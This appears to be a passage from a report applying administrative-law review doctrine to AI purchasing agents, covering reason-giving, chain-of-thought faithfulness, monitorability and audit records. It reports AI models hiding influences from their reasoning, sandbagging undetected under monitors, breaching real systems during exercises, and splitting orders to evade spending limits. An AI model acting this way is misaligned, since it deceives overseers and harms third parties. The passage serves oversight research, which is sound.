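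Gersen and Vermeule's case for thin review only partly applies to this agent. Looking up a delivery price takes it almost no time, so lack of time is a poor excuse. The agent can still be excused for lacking information that no search would reveal, such as whether a new supplier will go bankrupt next month.

The rule on changes of position is harder to apply to agents. A reviewer can expect an official who abandons an old policy to know about it. But an agent that starts each run without memory of the last may not know that the firm has bought from the same supplier for years. Its deployer has to give it the purchasing history before a reviewer can fairly ask why it departed from past practice.

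Sorting questions into these categories is also harder than the example suggests. If the agent may buy "workshop supplies" and buys a coolant pump, the reviewer has to interpret the phrase and find out what the pump is for. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that in the 1940s it had deferred to agencies on such mixed questions in some cases but not in others. Firms can reduce the difficulty by stating which choices they are leaving to the agent. An instruction to buy "a sensible quantity" lets the agent choose the number, so a reviewer should ask whether 30 drums was sensible, not whether it was the best number.

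### Has the agent earned any deference?

Courts defer to government agencies for reasons that may not apply to AI agents. Legislatures chose the agencies to decide, officials have expertise, and courts presume that they act in good faith. A deployer also chooses its agent, but that does not show that the agent has expertise. Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents imitate causal reasoning and so may mistake a correlation for a cause, and that an agent built elsewhere may accept risks its user would not. Expertise in one part of a task is also poor evidence of expertise in another. For example, a purchasing agent might compare prices perfectly and still misjudge how much a stopped machine costs the workshop.

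The presumption of good faith is weaker still for an agent. In the e-cigarette case, the justices declined to look beyond the FDA's account partly because investigating officials' motives intrudes on another branch of government. That concern does not arise when a manager inspects an agent's files, so the manager has no principled reason to take the agent's account on trust. The main reason for restraint is the reviewer's limited time. This favours adjusting the depth of review to the stakes, so that a 40-euro box of gloves does not get close examination. Canadian courts similarly expect fuller reasons for more serious decisions.

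In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo proposes that public agencies that use AI to make decisions should earn deference from courts through testing, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit". An agency would document its system, measure its performance, test it for ways to fail, monitor it in use and have an independent party verify that all this met a set standard. Courts would then presume that the technical parts of the agency's decisions were reasonable. Someone challenging a decision could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by arguing generally that AI is untrustworthy. An agency that skipped the audit would face more sceptical review.

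In the workshop, an audit might test the agent on thousands of past purchases before it spends any money. If the agent passed, the manager could presume that its ordinary choices of supplier were reasonable and spend the time saved on unusual orders. The manager would still decide independently whether an order broke the spending limit, because Caputo's presumption covers only technical matters.

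Caputo blames procedure for slowing government down, and considers the objection that the proposal adds more of it. Caputo replies that one audit can support many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work it covers, but accepts that the proposal fails if audits cost proportionately more as systems become more complex. Nobody has yet tried the proposal on a scale that would settle the question. It also moves the problem of trust to the auditors, because judges can confirm that an audit took place but cannot tell whether its tests were any good.

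A second difficulty is that an audit describes a system's general performance, while a reviewer must judge a particular decision. Suppose an audit correctly finds that ten in every 10,000 of the agent's actions are faulty, or 0.1%, and that six of those ten involve a supplier new to the firm, as do 100 of the 9,990 sound actions. An order from a new supplier then has a 6 in 106 chance of being faulty, or about 5.7%, which is more than fifty times the average. A manager who relied on the audit to approve the cutting-fluid order without a close look would be making a mistake. The presumption should weaken whenever an order has features that are more common in faulty orders than in sound ones.

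An audit also goes out of date. Caputo would require fresh documentation and public notice when an update materially changes a system's results, the factors behind them or the people they affect. A new version of the underlying model or a new set of tools could make such a change to a purchasing agent overnight. A firm that changes either should treat the earlier audit pass as evidence about a different agent until it repeats the relevant tests.

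### Would a competent person have done better?

An auditor still needs to know what counts as a good enough decision. Reed and colleagues consider this question for rules that set open-ended standards, such as reasonable care. Judges usually decide whether a person met such a standard by imagining themselves in that person's position, which they cannot do with an AI system. Reed and colleagues tentatively propose that a system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Where performance can be measured well, as in reading medical scans, regulators could make human performance the initial minimum and raise the minimum over time. Elsewhere, people who do the same job could judge the system's work, as doctors judge other doctors.

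British law already contains a version of this standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Reed and colleagues allow exceptions. For example, patients might accept a diagnostic system slightly worse than a specialist if specialists are scarce and the system greatly shortens the wait.

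The standard is easy to apply to the cutting-fluid order. An experienced buyer would probably have remembered the leak and asked about express delivery, so the agent fell short of it. The standard also helps prevent excessive strictness, since a manager who forgives a human buyer for an estimate that turns out to be slightly wrong should forgive the agent for the same error.

But the result depends on which human the reviewer compares the agent with. A new office assistant is a much easier standard to meet than a buyer with twenty years' experience. Even an experienced buyer can be too low a standard. No buyer can read 400 catalogues in a morning, but an agent that can should still be criticised for missing a price that only such a search would find. Reviewers also need to decide whether to compare single decisions or whole records. Over a year, an agent might make half as many mistakes as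 a good buyer and still make one that no buyer would, such as ordering 3,000 drums for a storeroom that holds 40. The agent would pass on its yearly record, but the manager would still have good reason to find out what caused that order and stop the agent from repeating it.

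## What reasons must an agent give, and can they be believed?

A manager cannot learn from an audit of an agent's past performance why it ordered 3,000 drums for a storeroom that holds 40. The manager can ask the agent, but a language model, like a human official, can write a fluent justification for almost any action. Administrative law therefore requires officials to explain a decision by the grounds on which they took it, which is called the reasoned-decision duty. An AI agent can meet that duty only if the reasons it writes are the ones that led to its action, and researchers have tested whether they are in several ways.

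### Grounds given at the time

The American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based" (quoted in Brandes, 2026, *Record Sufficiency*). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had refused to let a company's managers exchange shares they bought during its reorganisation for shares in the new company, on the ground that earlier court rulings forbade managers to profit in this way. The Supreme Court found that the rulings did not go that far. The SEC's lawyers also defended the order by citing the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court would not consider that argument because the agency had not relied on it. The SEC later reached the same result and justified it by its experience, and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

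*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) distinguishes explaining an old reason from adding a new one. In September 2017 the department ended a programme that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke's only reason was that the Attorney General considered the programme unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge had asked for a fuller explanation, Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen added that it was bad policy. The Supreme Court held that an agency may elaborate on its original reason but "may not provide new ones" unless it takes a new decision. The majority therefore ignored Nielsen's policy arguments and rejected Duke's decision, because she had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the work permits, or the hardship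 to people who had relied on the programme.

Justice Kavanaugh dissented on this point. He argued that the ban on post hoc rationalisation (a justification produced after the decision that was not the actual reason for it) applies to lawyers' arguments in court, not to a cabinet secretary's official explanation.

Both sides of that dispute assume that someone in the agency can give the reasons for its decision. The rule can be applied to a purchasing agent that orders cutting fluid from a new supplier and notes at the time that the usual supplier delivers too slowly. If the agent later adds that the usual supplier takes nine days and the stock would have lasted five, it is elaborating on that reason, but if it adds that the new fluid keeps longer, it is giving a new one. The manager may use the new reason to decide whether to keep the fluid, but not to judge whether the agent made the order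 properly.

### A reason given in time can still be false

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), an official gave a reason at the right time, but the Supreme Court did not believe it. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship because the Department of Justice needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Emails and testimony showed that Ross had wanted the question since he took office, that his staff had looked for another department to request it, and that the Justice Department did so only after Ross's department approached it. Five justices concluded that the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back, although the Court also held that the evidence before Ross could have supported the question. The government then dropped the question.

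The justices compared the explanation with what Ross and the staff had done and found that the two did not match, without claiming to know what Ross was thinking. Courts seldom go this far because they presume that officials act in good faith, and they will not reject a stated reason merely because an official may have had others as well.

### What the duty is for

European law states the duty more generally in Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they rest. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), security firms had complained that France was subsidising a competitor, and the European Commission rejected the complaint without adequately answering it. The Court of Justice held that a statement of reasons must be clear enough for the people concerned to understand the decision and for a court to review it. It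 need not cover every fact and point of law, and how much it must cover depends on context. Brandes notes that EU law treats missing reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

One purpose of the duty is accountability, since a person who knows why an official refused an application knows what to contest. The duty also lets a less expert reviewer check the steps of a decision, and the *Regents* majority added that fixing the reasons in advance spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing. Writing a reason down can also improve the decision. A buyer who has to write "the usual supplier is too slow" may think to look up express delivery.

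These laws bind institutions, not their software. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, for example, a deployer must in some cases tell people who ask what part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and what the decision was mainly based on. But a deployer that does not know why its agent acted can only pass on the reason the agent wrote. If that reason is false, a reviewer who tests it is not checking the actual basis for the decision.

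### Do models mention what influenced them?

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer or act. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that these traces often resemble coherent arguments and plans, so readers can easily assume they report the model's true reasons. Whether traces deserve that trust depends on their faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its output.

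In the best-known test, from 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not a sign of honesty.

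Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These figures depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the earlier one, and Young thinks blunter hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the gap. A second way of classifying the same traces raised the overall average to 82.6%. Young compared one run with the hint to one without it, so some answers may have changed for other reasons. The models were also answering quiz questions, which is very different from running a workshop's purchasing.

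A reviewer can learn more from the differences between hints than from the averages. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. If agents behave similarly, they may be least likely to mention ordinary influences, such as what they did last time.

Young also searched the reasoning traces and the final answers separately for words that acknowledged the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A keyword search is crude, but the gap appeared in all 12 models. According to *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), companies that sell access to closed models usually hide the raw reasoning and show only answers or summaries. A firm that rents such a model may therefore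 have to judge its agent on text that is less likely to disclose what influenced the agent.

Sometimes a trace omits the real cause because the model did not need the trace to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer, and other research in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed them to do the task well. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the difference to task difficulty, while *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that the model's family has a stronger effect. An agent probably needs no written reasoning to reorder the same gloves as last month, but it may well need some to compare ten quotes with different delivery dates and discounts. Its reasons for the harder decision may therefore be more reliable.

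### Is an incomplete explanation good enough?

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that faithfulness is the wrong thing to measure because it is too strict a requirement and perhaps impossible to test. They instead measure monitorability, which is whether a monitor (a person or another AI model) can use an agent's reasoning to work out some property of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its written reasoning is then not fully faithful, but a monitor who knows this step can still follow it. A purchasing agent's reasoning could likewise omit much of what the agent did and still be monitorable, as long as a reviewer could tell that a supplier's advertisement had swayed it.

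*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of test that OpenAI uses. Intervention tests change something in the model's input and check whether the monitor can detect the change's influence. Process tests check whether the trace of a correct answer shows a valid route to it. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can spot behaviour that the researchers have identified independently, such as cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution.

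Fu and colleagues found that the score OpenAI uses for intervention tests can be too generous. Suppose a supplier's advertisement raises the share of runs in which the agent picks that supplier from 20% to 50%. Of every 100 picks made with the advertisement present, at least 60 happened because of it, and up to 40 might have happened anyway. Now suppose the monitor reports the advertisement's influence in 48 of the 100. If all 48 reports fall among the 60 picks that the advertisement caused, the monitor caught 80% of them. But 40 reports might concern the picks that would have happened anyway, leaving only 8 of the 60, or about 13%. In general, if R is the share of picks that must be due to the advertisement and T is the share that the monitor flags, the true detection rate lies between

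(T + R − 1) ÷ R and T ÷ R,

within the limits of 0 and 1. OpenAI's score is the upper figure. The two figures meet when the agent would never have made the choice without the intervention, so a firm testing its own agent learns most by trying to tempt it into purchases it otherwise never makes.

Fu and colleagues also trained models to describe how the added information affected them, and monitorability generally improved on both measures. In one exception, a small model's upper score on a task rose by 12 points while its lower score fell by 6. Fu and colleagues caution that better scores do not prove that monitors catch more of the choices an intervention caused.

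OpenAI's most capable models have become harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September, its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra had more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Most of these findings come from such adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. But a reviewer who relied on the earlier model's reasoning text would have to test whether Astra's is as revealing.

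### When reviewers believed the stated reason

Anthropic has examined a case in which its reviewers accepted an agent's explanation too quickly. During a security exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to break into a fictional company's systems. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model published a malicious package in a public software library, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real company's database. Throughout, the model described the environment as a simulation in its reasoning.

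In its first report, in July 2026, Anthropic took that reasoning at face value. After several experiments changed its view, the company withdrew the conclusion in September and said it regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

In one case, the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of what it saw.

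In another test, the researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package and added signs that the systems were real. In about 88% of runs, up from 11%, the model now acknowledged that its target might be real, but it still took the harmful actions in roughly 45%, about as often as before. The stated belief did have some effect. When the researchers inserted a line stating flatly that the target was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to publish the package by that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

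The researchers also paused the run and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. It admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when they described the answer as a private note. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. A manager who asks a purchasing agent to explain last week's order faces the same problem, and the agent may also have no memory of the order. The model then answers from the records it is given, much like an official who has inherited a predecessor's papers. The *Regents* majority is therefore a better guide for agents than Kavanaugh's dissent, since even a sincere later answer may be a guess about why the agent acted.

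Sometimes reviewers cannot ask an agent for its reasons. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that neither they nor OpenAI's researchers could question the main model involved.

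Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it used AI models to classify many of the results. It replayed only parts of the run, and the replays may not reproduce how the model originally behaved. The company still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. However, Anthropic also tested a form of after-the-fact review, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning once a run is over. The monitor would have missed the incident because it would have classified the run as harmless based on the model's talk of a simulation.

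### Reading the model instead of its account

If a model's text is unreliable, reviewers could try to examine the computation behind it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's tool for translating a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it works, into ordinary sentences. The tool consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model computed. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated without saying so.

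The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly require the sentences to be true. Anthropic warns in its incident report that the tool can make things up. It found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from the model's internal state.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that, as of December 2026, Anthropic's team has found it difficult to give a complete account of how models work and now concentrates on nearer safety problems. The team has had more success translating models' internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on this approach, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey adds that the tools are becoming more necessary because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its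 reasoning, so a growing part of what reviewers want to know may never appear in the trace.

Most deployers could not use such tools anyway. A workshop that rents a closed model can see the model's text but not its activations, so the workshop would have to ask the developer to investigate.

### Nobody can read an official's mind either

Legal writers disagree about what these limits mean for government decisions. Ping sets the strictest requirements in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, arguing that an AI tool that makes decisions for an agency should use the evidence accurately and explain itself in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the result. Its explanation should also match the process the model followed, since *Chenery* generally rules out justifications offered after the decision. Ping doubts that chain-of-thought prompting can meet these requirements yet, and worries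 that a plausible explanation will make users trust a wrong answer.

Salem, writing in The Regulatory Review, doubts that existing doctrine is adequate. An agency cannot tell which factors influenced a model's output, so it cannot know whether any were improper. Amazon once built a model to rank job applicants that marked down applications containing the word "women's". The company abandoned the project because it could not guarantee that a corrected version would be free of bias. An agency that adopted a recommendation from such a model would be relying on an improper factor, whatever explanation came with it.

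*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) raises an objection that would remain even if traces were perfectly faithful. Pasquale argues that a legal decision should reflect a person's real engagement with the case, and that many decisions need a human who can state the reasons and respond to the arguments. Nevada planned to have an AI tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee to approve or revise each one. Pasquale fears that referees will simply sign the drafts. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, judges held that a minister who had to consider people's submissions could not rely on someone else's summary of them. Pasquale exempts simple, low-stakes decisions, which would surely include most orders for cutting fluid. The objection is stronger when an agent refuses someone a benefit.

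Courts cannot see into human officials' minds either, which is the obvious objection to Ping and Salem. An official can decide for a forbidden reason and write down a permitted one, so judges check the procedure and the stated grounds instead. Salem rejects this comparison for AI because governments need human officials but can do without AI. Models also lack the safeguards that apply to officials, who swear oaths, have civil service and whistleblower protections that help them speak candidly, and are subject to freedom-of-information laws that discourage false accounts.

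Salem's first argument is a reason to keep AI out of certain decisions, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose organisation already uses an agent, and the people who would decide instead also make mistakes. The point about safeguards is stronger. The Supreme Court caught the false reason in the census case because Ross's staff had written emails and had to testify. An agent working alone has no colleagues to contradict it and risks nothing by giving a false account.

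But researchers can test agents in a way that they cannot test officials. Nobody could repeat Ross's 2017 decision without the Justice Department's request to see whether he would still have added the question to the census. Anthropic's researchers did something very similar with Mythos 5. The comparison with officials therefore answers anyone who thinks review is impossible without access to the true reasoning, but it does not show that an agent's stated reasons deserve the trust that courts give to officials.

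### Reasons a reviewer can use

A reviewer can still ask for reasons that the agent records before it acts. The workshop's payment system could refuse to release money until the agent has briefly stated in writing why it chose this product, quantity and supplier. Nobody has to read the statement before the payment, so this takes far less time than prior approval. Filing the statement first also stops the agent from changing its reasons after an order goes wrong, which is the part of *Chenery* that is easiest to apply to agents.

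Requiring an agent to give reasons does not stop it from choosing first and then composing a respectable reason. Brandes distinguishes a correctly formed record from a true one, and found that a false record can pass every automatic check. Even genuine statements can be uninformative. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 such statements from 25 platforms, and 18 had no free text explaining why the content fell under the rule. An agent required to fill in a "reason" box could likewise write "best value" every time.

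It is better to ask the agent which fact would have changed its decision. A reviewer can test an answer such as "I would have used the usual supplier if it could deliver within five days." Fu and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts that trains models to predict how they would answer under different conditions, though so far only on questions with two options.

The reviewer can then compare the reason with the agent's conduct. The easiest check is whether the facts were right, for example whether the usual supplier needed nine days and had no express service. The next check uses the method from the census case. If the agent rejected one supplier for slow delivery but accepted nine days from three others that month, delivery time was probably not the deciding factor.

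For a large or strange order, the firm can rerun the decision in a copy of the system that cannot spend money. Suppose the agent picks the new supplier in 90 of 100 reruns with the original catalogue. The firm then changes only the usual supplier's delivery time, to two days, and does another 100 reruns. If the agent now picks the new supplier only 10 times, the result supports the stated reason. If it still picks the new supplier 85 times, delivery time had little to do with the choice. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a related test for systems that control vehicles, in which researchers overwrite the system's written plan. If they change "keep lane" to "turn right", a system that acts on its plan should turn right.

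Such tests can confirm a reason as well as refute it. In another incident that Anthropic investigated, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after assuming that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the assumption seems to have contributed to the attack.

The reruns can mislead when an agent had two reasons that were each sufficient. If the new supplier was also much cheaper, the agent might still choose it when the old one's delivery is made faster, even though slow delivery alone would have ruled the old one out. The reviewer has to vary price and delivery separately and then together. The firm also needs the same model version and inputs, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test.

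How a firm responds to candid reasons affects whether it keeps getting them. Fu and colleagues note that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its misconduct, and Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid putting direct training pressure on reasoning traces for this reason. If the purchasing agent writes that it split an order to stay under its limit, the firm should reverse the order and close the loophole. If a developer instead trained the agent to stop writing such sentences, the agent might still split orders but give more innocent-sounding reasons. Where a firm can neither check a reason against other evidence nor rerun the decision, the reviewer should ignore the reason and judge the order on its facts.

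## What records would an agent need to keep?

A reviewer who judges an order on its facts needs a record of what the agent knew and did when it placed the order. Courts that review government decisions use the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. A 2013 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists what this record should contain in rulemaking. Besides notices, public comments and transcripts, it includes anything else the agency considered. A document counts as considered if an official read it to judge whether it might matter, even if the official then disagreed with it or did not rely on it. Without that rule, an agency could include only the evidence in its favour. ACUS also recommends an index, a custodian and an official who certifies the record to the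 court.

### Why the record has to exist already

In the US Supreme Court case *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), residents and conservation groups challenged a six-lane highway that would destroy 26 acres of a park in Memphis. Federal law let the Secretary of Transportation fund such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary approved it without explaining why no other route would do. The lower courts relied on affidavits that the government submitted for the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court rejected these as post hoc rationalisations. The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to review the "whole record", so the justices sent the case back for the trial court to examine everything that was before the Secretary when he made the decision.

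If the record did not show which factors officials had weighed, the justices said, the trial court could question the officials, which courts usually avoid, or accept new written findings from the Secretary and read them critically. Two years later, the US Supreme Court's *Camp v. Pitts* (1973) limited what a court may do about a thin explanation. The Comptroller of the Currency, who licenses national banks, had refused to allow a new bank in a South Carolina town and explained why in two short letters. An appeals court found the letters too unclear to review and ordered a new trial with fresh evidence. The Supreme Court disagreed, because review should focus on "the administrative record already in existence". A court that needs more explanation should get it from the agency. The letters were curt but gave the deciding reason, that the area did not need another bank. If the record did not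 support that reason, the court had to cancel the refusal and return the application to the Comptroller.

An AI agent's later explanation may be a guess, so asking for one works less well than it does with an official, and the agent's record has to be fuller from the start. Software can save every page an agent opened, whereas nobody could list everything an official read. Justice Blackmun attributed the sketchy record in *Overton Park* to a decade of planning by several officials under changing laws. An agent's record could become just as confusing if the firm replaced the model and rewrote its purchasing policy without recording the dates.

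### From the whole process to a single action

Researchers have proposed several kinds of record that differ mainly in what they cover. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes records of the whole process by which an organisation makes automated decisions. Its approach comes from English administrative law, in which courts mostly examine how officials reached a decision and officials have no general duty to give reasons. The framework has four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to account to whom, then keeps information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people receiving the account. The records must show what people and software actually do, because this often differs from the written procedure.

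The early stages matter even for a single purchase. The minutes of the meeting where the firm set its 5,000-euro limit might show whether it meant the limit to include delivery. The workshop's agent could not have logged anything that shows this when it ordered the cutting fluid.

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of the records open. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) are more specific about individual actions. They say an auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and how well the record is protected against alteration. The context includes failed attempts. If the payment system refused an order for 5,200 euros and the agent then had the delivery billed separately, an auditor who saw only the second attempt would not know that the agent had got around a refusal.

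Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts for each rule: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. They prove that if a rule depends on a detail the log never records, logging more events will not make compliance decidable. For example, if the workshop's limit includes delivery but its log omits delivery charges, nobody can tell whether a 4,800-euro order complied, even if the log contains every order the agent placed.

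They also tested whether keeping such records is practical. Their software intercepts each action, checks it against policy and writes a signed record before the action goes ahead. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. The records identified the component that acted but only part of the chain of agents and people who had passed the task to it.

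Reconstructing a missing record was much harder. In another experiment, Nian and colleagues hid statistical signals in the text that each of several agents wrote, then removed all the names. The signals identified the right agent only 21% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The researchers have not yet fully audited a working system, and their framework covers only rules that a machine can check.

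*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo) proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would document the system behind the decisions and become part of an agency's administrative record. Besides test results, it would describe what the system decides and how much discretion its human reviewers use in practice. It would also cover the system's data, known weaknesses, monitoring plan, available explanations, changes over time, responsible officials and contracts with suppliers. The dossier would need more detail when the stakes are higher. One dossier can cover thousands of decisions, so the record of each order would only need to identify the version of the system that made it.

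That saving disappears if the system has changed since the dossier was written, so Caputo wants fresh documentation after a material update. Agencies would set limits in advance on how much results may change. Caputo suggests running the old and new versions on the same test cases and comparing their internal activity to find out whether the model now relies on different factors. A workshop that rents its model could compare the two versions' choices instead. If the old version sent 10 of 200 past orders to unfamiliar suppliers and the new one sent 30, the workshop should treat the change as material even if total spending was the same.

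### Complete forms with no answers in them

Brandes considers the record of one decision. It must be true, and it should let a reader explain the decision, see how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes argues that this takes answers to ten questions:

1. What did someone assert, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision rest on?
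4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What was the outcome, and where and for how long does it hold?
7. What does the outcome not establish?
8. What has to remain true for it to hold?
9. Could someone else re-derive the decision, and which parts could they not repeat?
10. Where can people challenge it, and on what grounds?

Brandes defends the list by removing one question at a time and checking what a reader can no longer do. It is easy to forget to record what an outcome does not establish. For example, the cutting-fluid order shows that the workshop bought from a new supplier once, not that it approved the supplier. An agent that later found the order in the purchasing history could easily mistake the purchase for approval.

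Brandes then tested how much of this a computer can check, starting with three invented records, about a label in a dataset, the release of an image and a change to a clinical-trial registry. Brandes made 164 variants with one defect each. Of these, 51 lacked a required section, 60 had a blank answer, 23 lacked a field needed for that type of decision, and 30 had two parts that conflicted. The standard automatic check, called schema validation, confirms that a file has the right sections and types of data. It rejected all 51 variants with a missing section and accepted the other 113. Three further checks caught the rest.

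These figures do not measure how often such checks would catch faults in real records, because Brandes designed both the defects and the extra checks. Two other results are more informative. Schema validation accepted a record in which all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were blank. A truthful record of a wrong decision passed every check, so someone would still have to read it and apply the stated rule to the listed evidence to find the mistake.

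Brandes also checked the platforms' 25 Digital Services Act statements, nearly all from a single day, against the ten questions. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes checked the grades. All 25 identified who had decided and what restriction the platform had imposed, but none explained how to re-derive the decision or where to challenge it. Only one hinted at why the matter had been unsettled, describing a user as "suspected" of breaking a rule, and only one mentioned a condition the restriction depended on. One platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty".

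The statements lack challenge routes partly because the public database has no field for them. The Act requires platforms to tell affected users how to seek redress, but Brandes did not see the notices that users received. For anyone designing an agent's records, the statements still suggest that people rarely volunteer information a form does not request, and that making a field compulsory ensures it is filled in but not that the answer is useful.

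### What the rules require

The EU AI Act specifies less about what records must contain than any of these proposals. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this requirement does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

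The logging duties do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery. The Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed dates replaced the European Commission's plan to link the delay to readiness.

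An agent that buys cutting fluid probably falls outside both groups, so the workshop would have to keep records for its own reasons. Six months would also be a rather short time to keep them, because the 30 drums would last about that long and staff might find that the last few had spoiled just as the firm deleted the log.

Technical standards could supply the detail that the Act leaves out, but the ones Zhao surveyed in September 2026 were still drafts. ISO, the international standards body, has a project on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted AI 200-2 on evaluation and AI 300-1 on documentation. AI 300-1 covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so a firm could follow it without recording its agent's payment tool or spending limit.

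The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a draft called AIMS on how agents obtain and prove permission to act. It sets a minimum of seven fields for audit records, including the action the agent requested but not the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect. A log that met only this minimum could show that the agent placed an order without showing whether it was for 30 drums or 3,000. The draft may still change, and it creates no legal duty.

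### A minimum record for one order

Brandes's removal test can also help choose the fields for a run record, which holds everything kept about one agent run. The table lists eight fields, each with the question that nobody could answer without it and an illustrative entry for the cutting-fluid order.

| Field | Question left unanswered without it | Entry for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Model, tool and policy versions | Was this the system the firm had tested, and which rules applied? | Model 4.2; catalogue tool 1.8; payment tool 3.0; purchasing policy 7 |
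| Authority | Who allowed the action, and within what limits? | Purchasing manager's standing permission: workshop supplies up to 5,000 euros an order |
| Inputs seen | Did the evidence support the agent's view of the facts? | Current stock; last month's use (ten drums); usual supplier's standard delivery time (nine days); three other quotes. Available but not opened: earlier months' use; express delivery |
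| Options considered | Did the agent overlook an obvious alternative? | Usual supplier, rejected; three new suppliers at 160, 168 and 175 euros a drum |
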